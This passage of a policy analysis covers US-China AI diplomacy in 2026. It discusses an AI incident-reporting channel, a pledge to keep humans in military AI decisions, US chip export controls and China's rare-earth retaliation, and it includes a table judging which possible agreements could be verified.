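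At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) welcomed the decision and argued that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. An American official quoted by Fudan University said chip controls were "not a major topic" at the summit.

In September, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would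 justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The November meeting was a better test of whether talks could continue after new controls. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced its rule on chips in foreign data centres. The next day, China's foreign ministry said the rule went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But Trump and Xi still met as planned in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that competition over AI would not affect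 the agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

This supports McGuire's claim that the United States can cooperate with China on narrow safety matters while restricting its access to chips. But the November promise requires little of either country. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the promise will work. The announced terms of these agreements do not restrict any company's models or keep chips from terrorists, so they are weak evidence of whether Mallaby's broader deal was possible.

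The table applies two of McDonnell's conditions to these agreements and to some possible ones. The entries for AI are rough judgements.

| Agreement | Which side would gain on the other? | Could a country cheat in secret? |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet terms for the NPT, 1966 | Neither | Hardly |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Neither | Yes, by not reporting |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions, 2026 | Probably neither | Yes |
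| Ban on all powerful open-weight models | United States | Hardly |
| Ban on open-weight models that help make pathogens | Probably neither | Hardly, if both can test published models |
| Freeze on frontier training | United States, while it leads | Yes, without inspections |

The pathogen ban looks like the best candidate for a further agreement, although the two sides would have to agree on a test for danger. The incident channel could be a place to start. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends using it for shared risks, such as misuse by terrorists and loss of control, and dealing elsewhere with attacks by either government. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals, for instance, Beijing could quickly share what it knew, and Washington would be less likely to mistake the incident for an attack by the Chinese government.

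Regular use would also make the channel more likely to last. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren point to the two countries' long-running talks on military safety at sea as a model. They find that such talks last when officials meet regularly and keep the subject narrow, and when both sides see some use in continuing.

### Chinese retaliation

China can also retaliate against the United States for the controls. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed licences to sell seven of them, including two that are critical for magnets in electric cars and missiles.

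In October 2025, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, a rule similar to US controls on chips. After trade talks, China suspended the October controls for a year but kept those from April.

Such pressure reportedly helped bring about the H20 sales of 2025, and it led Washington to shelve its rule on companies half-owned by restricted firms. South Korea and Taiwan had much less leverage when the United States demanded that they end their nuclear work in the 1970s. To hold China back, the United States has to maintain its controls through repeated bargaining over goods that have nothing to do with AI.

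Beijing's threats did not prevent the November chip rule. The day after the announcement, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later, it extended a suspension of other mineral restrictions on the United States until 27 January 2027. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation after the Shenzhen summit.

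The extension was only for two months, so it also keeps the threat available. The suspension of the October rare-earth controls ends sooner, on 10 January, the same day as the wider trade truce described in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Beijing will therefore have to decide whether to renew both suspensions before it sees the full effect of the chip rule, whose licensing deadline is in February.
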